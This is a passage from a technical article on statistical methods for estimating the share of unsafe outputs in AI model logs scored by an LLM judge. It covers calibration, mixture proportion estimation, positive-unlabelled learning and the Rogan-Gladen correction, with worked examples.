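Takahashi found that two changes nearly closed the gap with true labels. One was to start with soft pseudo-labels (probabilities) and gradually make them more like definite verdicts. The other was to freeze the intercept at its value from the original labelled data. This is good evidence that the intercept has to come from somewhere other than the pseudo-labels, though the paper measures classification errors, not the accuracy of an estimated rate. A tail-only estimator has no labelled data to take an intercept from.

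### Calibrating the index with human labels

The most direct remedy is to label a random sample of the log and fit a logistic regression of the true label on the index. The analyst already has the direction, so the regression only has to estimate $c$ and $k$. The analyst then averages the fitted probabilities over the whole log.

Fitting the model to a random labelled sample is much more robust than relying on the tails. The intercept forces the average prediction in that sample to match its share of unsafe outputs, even if the index is poor. If the sample is large enough, a poor index makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it much.

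*Semi-supervised Method for Risk Prediction with Doubly Censored EHR Data* (2026) proves a similar result for disease risk factors in health records, where some records show only that a disease began before or after the observed period. Its estimators combine a small labelled sample with a surrogate outcome for everyone else. The estimators converge to the right answer even if the model for the surrogate is wrong, and they are more precise than estimates from the labelled sample alone. The gain in precision depends on how closely the surrogate follows the true outcome.

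Zhang and colleagues say that methods without true labels typically can't recover the scale of the probabilities. To measure how many labels their own method saves, they simulated 10,000 records with 500 features and gave the method 100 labels. When the score's weights pointed in exactly the right direction, it did better than an ordinary lasso with 400 labels. When the direction was only roughly right, it did about as well as a lasso with 200. When the weights were misleading, it saved no labels. The comparisons covered both the ranking and the errors in the predicted probabilities.

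The features in these simulations were skewed counts, like those in real records. In further simulations with misspecified models and features that weren't elliptically symmetric, the method still outperformed a lasso trained on two or three times as many labels. These results are encouraging for text features, though the savings in labels may differ between logs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the tail-trained lasso on real records for coronary artery disease, rheumatoid arthritis and depression. Without human labels, it did much worse than the other methods on all three. This seems to conflict with the original arthritis study, where the lasso ranked patients about as well as models trained on 500 expert reviews. The choice of features probably explains part of the difference. The original study included the total mentions of arthritis among its features, while Zhang and colleagues used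 those mentions as the score. Most of the competing methods could also use the score directly when predicting the label.

Zhang and colleagues then calibrated the tail-trained index by regressing the true labels on the index and the score. For artery disease and arthritis, the calibrated index did as well as or better than models trained on the labels alone, and their own method beat it only slightly or moderately. For depression, it did worse than those models, and with 50 labels its AUC was about 0.1 below that of their own method. They suggest that the score, a count of diagnostic codes for depression, was a poor indicator of the disease. An analyst with extra labels should therefore use them to correct the index's direction as well as the intercept and slope.

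Liu, Liu and Guo (2023), in *Efficient Modeling of Surrogates to Improve Multi-source High-dimensional Integrative Regression*, reverse the order by first fitting a model to the true labels, then using it to help train a single-index model for the surrogate. They applied this method to the genetic risk of type 2 diabetes, combining records from two biobanks. Only one biobank had labels, and only for a small fraction of its patients.

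For safety logs, the main difficulty is that unsafe outputs are rare. A random sample of 100 outputs from the example log contains one unsafe output on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. No method can estimate an intercept reliably from so few. Estimating the rate only from the share of labelled outputs that are unsafe, with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, would take about 9,900 labels. A model with the exact unsafe share of each band would cut this to about 5,000, which is still ten times as many as the arthritis study had.

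### Assuming a shape for each class's scores

Another way to fill the gap is to make an assumption about how scores are distributed among safe and unsafe outputs. Write $f_1$ for the distribution of scores among unsafe outputs and $f_0$ for that among safe ones. The scores in the log then follow the mixture

$$f(s) = \pi f_1(s) + (1 - \pi) f_0(s).$$

The scores determine $\pi$ if the analyst knows the shapes of the safe and unsafe score distributions and the two shapes differ. They can't determine $\pi$ if the shapes could be anything, because any division of the log into safe and unsafe outputs gives a pair of shapes that fits the scores perfectly. A common compromise is to assume a family, such as two normal distributions, and estimate the means, variances and $\pi$ together.

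The unsafe share in the middle then comes from the assumed shape, so a small error in that shape can have a large effect when unsafe outputs are rare. Suppose 1% of the safe outputs in a log like the example log are difficult cases, such as news reports that quote threats, and their scores have the same distribution as those of unsafe outputs. A mixture model would group these 9,900 outputs with the 10,000 unsafe ones. Even if it fitted the scores perfectly, it would estimate a rate of 1.99%, about twice the true rate.

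Some labels can reduce this risk. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, fit a mixture to the scores of several classifiers at once, using a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Their method, Semi-Supervised Model Evaluation, works like this:

1. Transform the classifiers' probabilities so that they can take any value, because densities are hard to estimate near 0 and 1.
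2. Give each unlabelled example a starting label, drawn at random according to the classifiers' average score.
3. Estimate the distribution of scores in each class, along with the share of examples in each class.
4. Use these estimates to update the probability that each unlabelled example belongs to each class. Labelled examples keep their true labels.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 1,000 rounds.

The class shares in step 3 include an estimate of the unsafe rate, but Shanmugam and colleagues designed the method to measure how good the classifiers are. They tested it on five datasets, including social media comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled examples, its estimates of the classifiers' accuracy were off by an average of 1.5 percentage points, compared with 3.4 for the closest competitor. Averaged over tasks and measures, its error was 5.1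 times smaller than when using the 20 labels alone.

The advantage shrinks with more labels. In one comparison, it fell from 5.6 times with 20 labels to 1.6 times with 100. The method also did worse when Shanmugam and colleagues fitted it to one classifier at a time, as an analyst with a single judge would have to do. Adding judges should help most when they make different mistakes.

These results are impressive, but they don't establish that the method can estimate a very low rate. It fits flexible curves to the scores instead of assuming a normal distribution, which protects it from assuming the wrong shape. But flexible curves can fit many different divisions of the same scores about equally well, so the estimate probably depends a good deal on the true labels and on the classifiers' own scores, which set the starting labels. In a log with a 1% unsafe rate, a random sample of 20 labelled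 outputs would usually include no unsafe ones, and 1,000 unlabelled outputs would include about ten. A larger log would contain more unsafe outputs, but somebody would still have to find and label enough of them to show how their scores are distributed.

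## Adding known unsafe examples to turn the top scores into a rate

A developer may already have some unsafe outputs on file, from past incidents or from *red-teaming*, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. If the judge scores these outputs, the analyst can see how many of them land in the top band. Provided that they resemble the unsafe outputs in the log, that share is an estimate of tail sensitivity, and

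$$\pi \approx \frac{\text{share of the log in the top band}}{\text{share of known unsafe outputs in the top band}}.$$

In the example log, the top band holds 0.5% of all outputs and 49% of the unsafe ones. With representative known examples, the estimate is 0.5% / 0.49, or 1.02%, which is close to the true 1%. Strictly, this isn't a tail-only estimator, because some of the known examples score in the middle or at the bottom. The analyst needs those examples to estimate the share of unsafe outputs that the top band misses. The formula doesn't use the bottom band, whose purity was hard to check.

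This method doesn't need many examples. If 49 of 100 known unsafe outputs score in the top band, the 95% interval for the rate is about 0.85% to 1.28%. The standard error is about 0.1 percentage points, and a random sample would need about 9,900 labels to match it. But that sample would contain about 99 unsafe outputs, so the analyst saves work only if someone has already found the 100 examples another way.

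### Why an unsafe sample is not quite enough

Statisticians call this problem *mixture proportion estimation*. The scores in the log are a mixture of $f_1$, the distribution for unsafe outputs, and $f_0$, the distribution for safe ones. The analyst now has a sample from $f_1$ but none from $f_0$.

Even perfect knowledge of $f_1$ doesn't identify the rate. The rate in the example log could be 0.5% if 5,000 of the outputs that we call unsafe are really safe and happen to have the same spread of scores as the unsafe ones. The scores in the log and the scores of the known examples would be exactly the same. This argument works for any lower rate too.

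The earlier upper bound, the top band's share of the log divided by tail sensitivity, still holds, though. Here it is 1.02%, and every other cutoff gives a bound of the same kind:

| Outputs counted | Share of the log | Share of unsafe outputs | Ratio |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Top band | 0.5% | 49% | 1.02% |
| Top and middle bands | 10% | 91% | 10.99% |
| All outputs | 100% | 100% | 100% |

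The smallest ratio is the highest rate that fits the data. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020) write in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility* that all the popular methods that assume no particular shape for the distributions estimate this maximum. In their example, the true share is 0.5, but the data also fit a share of 0.7, so these methods return 0.7.

### Irreducibility and anchor sets

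The maximum equals the true rate if $f_0$ is *irreducible* with respect to $f_1$, meaning that $f_0$ isn't a mixture containing some of $f_1$. Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced this condition in 2010. It rules out the sceptic's story, in which some of the safe outputs have the same score distribution as the unsafe ones.

Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023) show in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* that irreducibility is equivalent to the chance that an output is unsafe getting arbitrarily close to 100% somewhere on the scale. Extreme-tail surrogacy already requires this at the highest scores, so an analyst who accepts surrogacy also accepts irreducibility.

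Irreducibility can hold even when a safe output could get any score. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* gives the example of two normal distributions with different means.

In that 2013 paper, irreducibility holds if the class with known examples, here the unsafe outputs, is at least as spread out as the other. If the safe scores were more spread out than the unsafe ones, the very highest scores would belong mostly to safe outputs.

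When irreducibility fails, the estimate is too high, and known unsafe examples don't help. Yao and colleagues show that the bias is $(1-\pi)\beta$, where $\beta$ is the largest share of safe outputs that could pass for a sample of unsafe ones. In the earlier log with difficult cases, $\beta$ is 1%, so the bias is 0.99 percentage points and the estimate is 1.99% again.

Zhu and colleagues describe several applications where irreducibility is likely to fail. In marketing, for instance, no set of facts about a customer makes a purchase certain. Irreducibility could fail for a log in the same way if a policy depends on information the judge isn't given, such as the user's age.

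Yao and colleagues point out that the condition is hard to check because the analyst has no sample of the safe class. Checking is slightly easier with logs, since people can read some of the top band. Zhu and colleagues prove that if the analyst knows the highest chance of being unsafe within some region, multiplying the region's smallest ratio by that chance gives the true rate. If the top band is treated as a single score value, the result is 0.98 × 1.02%, or about 1%.

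If researchers assume only irreducibility, estimates can also converge arbitrarily slowly, because the purity might approach 100% only at scores that almost no output reaches. They therefore often assume an *anchor set*, a region that contains a nonzero share of the unsafe outputs and no safe ones. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller sample's size.

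In *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) use everything above a score cutoff as the anchor set, which they call a *pure positive bin*. Some earlier methods needed the best possible classifier for separating known positives from unlabelled data, but their method can still work if the classifier ranks outputs badly below the cutoff.

### The same calculation with p-values

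Statisticians who run thousands of tests at once face a similar problem when they estimate how many of their *null hypotheses*, such as "this gene has no effect", are true. When a null hypothesis is true, its p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Real effects mostly produce small p-values, so the large ones come almost entirely from true nulls.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 p-values are above 0.5. Half of all true nulls should fall there, so there are about 400 / 0.5 = 800 true nulls. Storey proposed an estimator of this kind in 2002. Large p-values correspond to the top band, and the 0.5 corresponds to tail sensitivity. If some real effects also produce large p-values, the estimate is too high, as it is when safe outputs score in the top band.

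Lin and Long (2018) show in *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that an established ratio method for mixture proportions is a variant of Storey's. As they note, theory supplies the distribution of p-values under a true null, whereas the analyst here has to estimate the distribution of scores among unsafe outputs from examples, which may be few or unrepresentative.

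Lin and Long also prove that an analyst can replace many features with one score without losing any information about the maximum proportion, provided the score is the exact probability that an output comes from the known examples rather than the log. A judge's score isn't this probability, but each of its cutoffs still gives a valid upper bound if the examples are representative, though a worse judge gives looser bounds.

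### Best Bin Estimation

With a real score, the analyst has to choose among many possible cutoffs. A high cutoff lets in fewer safe outputs, but if only two known examples score above it, the ratio is mostly noise. Taking the smallest of many noisy ratios would also tend to pick one that is too small by chance.

Garg and colleagues' method, *Best Bin Estimation*, handles this trade-off. Write $R_{\text{log}}(c)$, $R_{\text{unsafe}}(c)$ and $R_{\text{safe}}(c)$ for the shares of the log, of unsafe outputs and of safe outputs that score at least $c$. A hat marks an estimate from a sample. With $n_{\text{log}}$ outputs from the log and $n_{\text{known}}$ known unsafe examples, the method works as follows:

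1. Score both samples with a classifier that wasn't trained on them.
2. At every cutoff, calculate the ratio $\hat R_{\text{log}}(c) / \hat R_{\text{unsafe}}(c)$.
3. Add a margin for sampling error,

$$\frac{1+\gamma}{\hat R_{\text{unsafe}}(c)}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_{\text{log}}}} + \sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n_{\text{known}}}}\right).$$

4. Choose the cutoff with the smallest total, and report the ratio there without the margin.

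The analyst picks $\delta$, the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. The small constant $\gamma$, which Garg and colleagues set to 0.01, stops the method from using a cutoff so high that almost no known unsafe example reaches it.

Let $c^*$ be the cutoff with the smallest true ratio. The guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and large enough samples,

$$\pi - E \;\le\; \hat\pi \;\le\; \pi + (1-\pi)\frac{R_{\text{safe}}(c^*)}{R_{\text{unsafe}}(c^*)} + E.$$

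Here $E$ is a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the smaller sample's size and grows as fewer unsafe outputs clear the cutoff. The middle term on the right is a bias that more data can't remove, though it is zero if there is a pure positive bin. For the top band of the example log, it is 0.99 × 0.000101 / 0.49, or 0.02 percentage points, which is the gap between 1.02% and 1%.

The bias barely changes as unsafe outputs get rarer, so it becomes larger relative to the true rate. If the same judge scored a log with a true rate of 0.01%, the ratio would be about 0.031%, roughly three times the true rate.

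When the true rate is low, the margin can also lead the method to use a cutoff that greatly overstates it. With 1,000 known examples and $\delta$ = 0.05, the totals for the example log are 11.0% at the upper cutoff and 16.3% at the lower one, so the method uses the upper cutoff and correctly reports 1.02%. With 100 known examples, the totals are 31.8% and 27.6%, so it uses the lower cutoff and reports 11%, about eleven times the true rate.

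This happens because the margin gives uncertainty about the known examples the same weight whatever the ratio is. Garg and colleagues' proof contains a sharper margin, in which the second square root is multiplied by the ratio. Using this margin would lead to the upper cutoff even with 100 examples. An analyst could also fix the top band in advance.

### How well it has worked

The 2021 experiments used much higher proportions, with half of the unlabelled data positive in the main comparisons. On IMDb film reviews, with the language model BERT as the classifier, Best Bin Estimation had an average absolute error of 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points. On CIFAR-10 photographs, with the ten kinds of object grouped into two classes and the image network ResNet as the classifier, the error was 0.091. An error of 0.011 is small when the true share is 0.5, but it is larger than the unsafe rate of the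 example log.

These figures also somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Garg and colleagues used true labels to pick the best point in the classifier's training, which an analyst couldn't do. With more training, the classifier memorised the unlabelled positives as negatives, and the estimates got much worse. To reduce this problem, they repeatedly estimated the share of positives, set aside that share of the unlabelled data as likely positives, and trained on the rest. This cut the error to 0.008 on IMDb and 0.026 on the photographs. A prompted judge that hasn't been trained on the log should avoid this memorisation.

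*Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses Best Bin Estimation to estimate a proportion needed for training, though its summary of the method gives the minimum of the ratio without the margin.

Kumar and Lambert (2023) say in *Positive Unlabeled Learning Selected Not At Random (PULSNAR)* that few methods had been tested with 5% positives or less. Their own tests included a true share of 1%, and at that share DEDPUL, an established method, estimated at least 2% on every dataset. Kumar and Lambert's method for representative examples came closer, but it still overestimated in all of their simulations with such examples, and by proportionally more when positives were rare.

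More recent work hasn't filled this gap. *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) tests only shares of 5 to 20%, and measures how well a classifier ranks cases, not how well it estimates the share. *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data* (Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre, 2025) compares whole distributions instead of looking for a pure bin, and gives an error bound that an analyst can calculate. That bound would be useful for a log, but only if it is smaller than the rate.

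Another recent method doesn't need a pure bin. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (Sang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the logarithm of $f_1/f_0$ is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. This assumption identifies the rate even when the classes overlap everywhere, and the method provides confidence intervals. However, it needs at least two informative features, and Sang and colleagues prove that it fails with only one. An analyst with a single judge score would have to add a second judge or some features of the text, and defend the assumption that their contributions to the log ratio are additive.

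### Do the known examples resemble the unsafe outputs in the log?

All of the estimates so far in this section depend on representative examples. The examples don't have to match the log's unsafe outputs in every respect, but the same share of them must score in the top band. Red-teaming examples may well fail this test:

| Share of known examples in the top band | Estimated unsafe rate |
| ---: | ---: |
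| 80% | 0.63% |
| 49% (representative) | 1.02% |
| 20% | 2.5% |

Testers often produce blatant violations, which are easy for a judge to detect, and this makes the estimate too low. The ratio is therefore no longer an upper bound on the rate. Testers may also keep the examples that got past an earlier filter. A judge similar to that filter would tend to miss them too, which makes the estimate too high.

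The worst choice is a collection that people built by reviewing the judge's highest scores. All of those examples are in the top band, so the estimate is 0.5% / 1, which is just the share of the log in the top band.

The scores in the log don't show any of this. At a rate of 2.5%, the example log would contain 25,000 unsafe outputs, 20,000 of them outside the top band. The 995,000 outputs outside that band could easily include that many.

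Medical researchers have the same difficulty. *Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Liu, Yeh and colleagues, 2024) cites a prostate cancer study in which 20 to 40% of the supposedly healthy comparison group had undetected cancer. Doctors may have missed these cases because the symptoms were milder, in which case the diagnosed patients would not represent the undiagnosed ones well.

Liu and colleagues allow the known and unlabelled positives to differ, but assume that the logarithm of the ratio between their distributions is a linear function of the features. They assume the same for the ratio between the negatives and the known positives. Under these assumptions, the data identify two groups and their sizes, but not which group is positive. In a log of outputs, the analyst can reasonably assume that the smaller group is the unsafe one. The method also gives confidence intervals and a test of whether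 the known and unlabelled positives have the same distribution.

That test would be very useful to an auditor, but its reliability depends on the formula. Liu and colleagues prove that the share of positives isn't identified without restrictions on how the distributions differ. If red-teaming examples differ from real misuse in a more complicated way than the formula allows, the test could miss the difference.

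### Estimating each kind of harm separately

A collection may be unrepresentative mainly because it has the wrong mix of harms. Suppose half of the unsafe outputs in the example log are explicit threats and half are dangerous advice. If 90% of the threats and 8% of the dangerous advice score in the top band, then 49% of all unsafe outputs do, as before. But if nine tenths of the known examples are threats, about 82% of the known examples score in the top band, and the estimate is 0.61%.

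Kumar and Lambert handle this by sorting the known positives into clusters, estimating each cluster's share of the unlabelled data, and adding up the results. In one set of simulations, the known positives contained equal numbers of five subtypes, but in the unlabelled data the most common subtype was 16 times as frequent as the rarest. Of the methods tested, only the clustered one gave estimates close to the true share at every value simulated.

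An analyst can't copy this with one general judge. Dividing the top band's 0.5% by 0.9 for threats and by 0.08 for advice gives 0.56% and 6.25%, but adding these to get 6.8% counts the whole top band twice. Kumar and Lambert train a separate classifier for each cluster. To do the same for a log, an analyst would need a separate judge for each kind of harm, with a top band that contains almost only that harm.

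The approach also assumes that every kind of unsafe output in the log has a counterpart among the known examples. Kumar and Lambert warn that the estimate may otherwise be too low. A kind of misuse that no tester has thought of would add nothing to the total.

### Where better examples could come from

The safest source of known unsafe examples is a random sample of the log labeled by humans, but a sample with enough unsafe outputs would also give the rate directly. Reusing the examples for later logs would save work if the judge still catches the same share of unsafe outputs in those logs.

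User complaints cost less to collect and don't depend on the judge. But users complain about what they notice and dislike, and someone who asked for dangerous instructions is unlikely to report getting them. Surveys have a similar bias. Sang and colleagues give the example of a European survey about undeclared paid work, in which the known positives are the people who admitted to it. These people may be quite different from those who concealed it.

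A second detector could also help if it works differently from the judge and people check what it finds. The share of its confirmed finds that score in the judge's top band would estimate tail sensitivity correctly if the detector were equally likely to find unsafe outputs inside and outside that band. Two language models with similar training would probably find the same cases easy, which would make the sensitivity estimate too high and the estimated unsafe-output rate too low.

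When no source is fully convincing, the analyst can give a range for tail sensitivity instead of a single value. If anything from 30% to 70% is plausible, the example log's rate is between about 0.7% and 1.7%. This is much narrower than the 0.5% to 10% from the extreme scores alone, but the sensitivity range has to be based on evidence about the examples.

### When some of the known examples are safe

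Known examples can also be mislabeled. If 10% of a collection is actually safe and the rest is representative, only 44.1% of the collection scores in the top band, and the estimate rises from 1.02% to 1.13%. An analyst who knows that the collection is 90% unsafe can correct for this by multiplying the estimate by 0.9.

If nobody knows how many of the labels are wrong, the analyst has two mixtures with unknown proportions, one in the log and one in the collection. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) studies this problem. Patrone, Binder and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Diagnostics (Part II)*, explain that it needs extra assumptions because there are four unknowns (two proportions and two score distributions) but only two observed distributions.

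For blood tests, Patrone and colleagues assume that some results occur only in infected people and others only in uninfected people. Applied to a log, this would mean a top band with no safe outputs and a bottom band with no unsafe ones. Write $\theta$ for the unsafe share of the collection. Then

$$\frac{\text{top share of log}}{\text{top share of collection}} = \frac{\pi}{\theta}, \qquad \frac{\text{bottom share of log}}{\text{bottom share of collection}} = \frac{1-\pi}{1-\theta}.$$

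The analyst can solve these two equations for $\pi$ and $\theta$. In the example log, the solution is an unsafe rate of 0.92% and a collection that is 81% unsafe, while the true values are 1% and 90%. The error comes mostly from the bottom band, where 9% of all unsafe outputs score. When a collection is mostly unsafe, nearly half of its examples in that band are unsafe. For a collection of a few hundred examples, having people recheck the labels would probably be better.

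## Correcting for safe outputs that score at the top

For the example log, dividing the top band's share by tail sensitivity gave 1.02%. This is slightly too high because 100 of the 5,000 outputs in the band are safe. An analyst who knows the tail false-positive rate can remove the error. Write $t$ for the top band's share of the log, $s$ for tail sensitivity and $f$ for the tail false-positive rate. The identity for the flagged share then becomes

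$$t = s\,\pi + f(1-\pi) = f + (s-f)\,\pi.$$

If no outputs were unsafe, the judge would still put a share $f$ of the log in the top band. Each percentage point of unsafe outputs then adds $s-f$ points to that share. Solving for the rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{t-f}{s-f}.$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction, now named after them, in 1978 for disease screening. For the example log, it gives (0.5% − 0.0101%) / (49% − 0.0101%), which is 1%.

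The correction fails if $s$ and $f$ are equal, because the top band's share is then the same whatever the unsafe rate. The result can also be negative if the estimate of $f$ exceeds the top band's share. Lee and colleagues, who use this estimator for language-model judges, report zero in that case.

### Choosing the cutoff

With the true error rates, every cutoff gives the right answer. If the analyst flags everything above the lower cutoff instead, the flagged share is 10%, sensitivity is 91%, the false-positive rate is 9.18%, and the formula again gives 1%. The choice matters because the analyst has to estimate $s$ and $f$ from labels. For a log of $N$ outputs and a calibration set with $m_{\text{safe}}$ safe and $m_{\text{unsafe}}$ unsafe outputs, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

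$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{t(1-t)}{N} + (1-\pi)^2\,\frac{f(1-f)}{m_{\text{safe}}} + \pi^2\,\frac{s(1-s)}{m_{\text{unsafe}}}\right].$$

The three terms in the brackets come from chance variation in the log, uncertainty about $f$ and uncertainty about $s$. The first term is small in a log of a million outputs. Suppose the analyst has labels for 10,000 safe outputs and 100 unsafe ones. The table compares the example log's two cutoffs with an invented, stricter one that catches 5% of the unsafe outputs and no safe ones. The last three columns are standard errors in percentage points.

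| Cutoff | $s$ | $f$ | $s-f$ | From $s$ | From $f$ | Combined |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Stricter | 5% | 0% | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Upper | 49% | 0.0101% | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Lower | 91% | 9.18% | 0.82 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Raising the cutoff removes false positives, but eventually so few known unsafe outputs score above it that the estimate of $s$ is mostly noise. The upper cutoff is the best of the three here.

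The difference $s-f$ equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where specificity is the share of safe outputs that the judge doesn't flag. Statisticians call this difference Youden's $J$ and often use it to measure a test's quality. An analyst who chose the cutoff with the highest $J$ would pick the lower one and get a standard error more than three times as large. When unsafe outputs are rare, errors in $f$ matter far more than errors in $s$, because almost every output is a possible false positive.

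### An interval that includes the judge's errors

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval from this variance. They calculate each error rate as if the calibration set contained one more correct verdict and one more mistake, so that a judge that makes no mistakes on a few labeled outputs isn't treated as perfect.

The interval was tested on a simulated judge with 90% sensitivity and a 30% false-positive rate, using 1,000 outputs to be judged and 200 calibration labels. Over 10,000 runs at each true rate, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. At all but a few true rates, intervals around the raw flagged share almost never did. But the simulated rates started at zero and rose in steps of five percentage points, so these runs provide little evidence about how the interval performs at a rate of 1%.

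They also applied the correction to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the votes as calibration labels, the intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95 to 99% of random splits and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Correcting a good judge's results with few calibration labels can make the ranking of models less accurate. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the raw shares ranked all six models correctly in 86% of splits, and the corrected shares did so in 46%. With four times as many calibration labels, the corrected shares ranked them correctly in 75% of splits, compared with 61% for the raw shares.

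The analyst can narrow the interval by choosing how many labels of each kind to collect. Lee and colleagues start with a pilot of about ten safe and ten unsafe examples, then aim for

$$\frac{m_{\text{safe}}}{m_{\text{unsafe}}} \approx \left(\frac{1}{t}-1\right)\sqrt{\frac{f}{1-s}}.$$

For the earlier judge with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate, this rule gives about 15 safe labels for each unsafe one, while minimising the variance directly gives about 46. The rule's ratio is too low because it uses the flagged share, 2.88%, in place of the true rate of 1%. This works when the two are close, but they often aren't when unsafe outputs are rare.

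### Is the correction better than human labels alone?

An analyst with a budget for human labels could also ignore the judge and count the unsafe outputs in a random sample. Lee and colleagues compare the two approaches when the judge scores an unlimited log and the calibration set is a random sample from it. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, it doesn't help at any true rate unless both are at least 85%. At a true rate of 1%, both must be about 99% for the judge to help.

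On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges tested was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark of human preferences, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

The judge in the example log also falls just short of the point where the correction helps. With a random calibration sample, the corrected estimate from the top band has a variance about 9% higher than a direct count from the same labels. Even with no false positives, the top band would have to contain about half of all unsafe outputs before the correction helped. Both methods depend on the few unsafe outputs in the sample, because the direct count uses their number and the correction uses how many of them score at the top.

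Like the simple ratio, the correction therefore saves work mainly when the unsafe examples come from somewhere else.

### When the judge separates the two classes poorly

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studies how the correction behaves as $J$ shrinks. The corrected estimate's variance contains $1/J^2$, so halving $J$ at least doubles the standard error if the other terms stay the same. Fiedler cites a 2003 paper by Matthias Greiner showing that the corrected estimate can have a larger mean squared error than the raw one. This happens when the correction adds more variance than the squared bias it removes.

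Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, where the rate being estimated is a model's accuracy. A judge read each model's reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration.

In law, the judge Mistral Large had a $J$ of only 0.14 on answers from the model Gemma 3 12B. It marked 72% of the test answers correct, but the true figure was 33%. The corrected estimate was 2%, with an interval from 0 to 38%. The interval contains the true figure but is nearly 40 points wide, even with about 370 calibration labels.

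Comparisons between models can fail more seriously. To save labels, an analyst might measure the judge's error rates on one model and use them to correct the results for both. The false-positive rate then cancels, and the estimated difference is the difference in flagged shares divided by $J$. If the judge's error rates differ between the two models, dividing by $J$ magnifies the resulting error.

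In biology, Mistral Large had a $J$ of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen. The raw shares put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models with Qwen's error rates put it 33 points behind, with an interval from 19 to 49 points. Correcting each model with its own error rates gave a difference near zero, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

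On the mathematics questions, the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero, although the two models were almost equally accurate. Sharing a correction had looked safer there because the models' $J$ values, 0.40 and 0.52, could have differed by chance. In simulations with a true gap of five points and a $J$ of 0.3 for one model, the shared correction was more biased than the raw shares when the other model's $J$ reached 0.6, and its intervals contained the true gap less often.

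Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and $J$ with intervals, and measuring them separately for each model before sharing them. This is good advice for logs too, but a high $J$ isn't enough when unsafe outputs are rare, as we saw with the lower cutoff.

### A false-positive rate too small to measure

The correction is easiest when the rate is high. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security vulnerabilities in add-on skills for AI agents, and its classifier flagged 26.1% of the skills. In a validation set of 200 skills, the classifier caught 52 of the 63 vulnerable ones and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 benign ones. The corrected rate was 26.5%, so the missed vulnerable skills and the false flags nearly cancelled out.

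If only 1% of skills had been vulnerable, the same classifier would have flagged about 6.6% of all skills. It wrongly flagged eight of 137 safe skills, which is compatible with a false-positive rate from about 2.5% to 11%, so correcting the 6.6% could give anything from zero to about 5%.

The top band of the example log has a much lower false-positive rate, but it also holds only 0.5% of the log. Suppose an analyst labels 500 safe outputs and none of them scores in the top band. The estimate of $f$ is then zero, and the corrected rate is 1.02%. But if the true false-positive rate were 0.6%, the analyst would still have a 5% chance of seeing no false positives in that sample. A judge with that rate would put 0.6% of a completely safe log in the top band, which is more than the 0.5% observed, so the analyst can't rule out an unsafe rate of zero.

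Lee and colleagues' interval runs from 0 to about 1.4% when 49 of 100 known unsafe outputs and none of 500 safe ones score in the top band.

If none of $n$ outputs labeled safe is a false positive, the 95% upper limit on $f$ is about $3/n$. About 600 labels would bring that limit down to the flagged share, but this would barely exclude a corrected rate of zero. Measuring a false-positive rate as low as 0.0101% takes tens of thousands of safe labels. With 30,000, the analyst would expect about three false positives. That count would put $f$ between roughly 0.002% and 0.03% and, if $s$ were known exactly, the corrected rate between 0.96% and 1.02%.

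Anyone who found those 30,000 safe outputs by reading random outputs from the log would also find about 300 unsafe ones. That sample would give the unsafe rate directly, without the judge, with a standard error of 0.06 percentage points.

Rarer behaviour requires reviewing more safe turns. At the 3.7 self-harm flags per 100,000 turns in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 study, reviewers would need to find no grader mistakes in about 81,000 safe turns just to rule out that every flag was false.

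*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views went to content that broke its rules. The team calculates that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of positive labels wrong. Missed violations matter less because they can lower the measured rate by at most the share missed, while false positives can multiply it many times over. The team therefore bases the amount of validation mainly on how many non-violating items it has to label.

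Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction if the estimated false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or if the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the team wants to detect. In the example log's top band, $f$ is 2% of the flagged share, too low to meet the first condition. The second condition should still trigger a correction, because the band misses half of the unsafe outputs.

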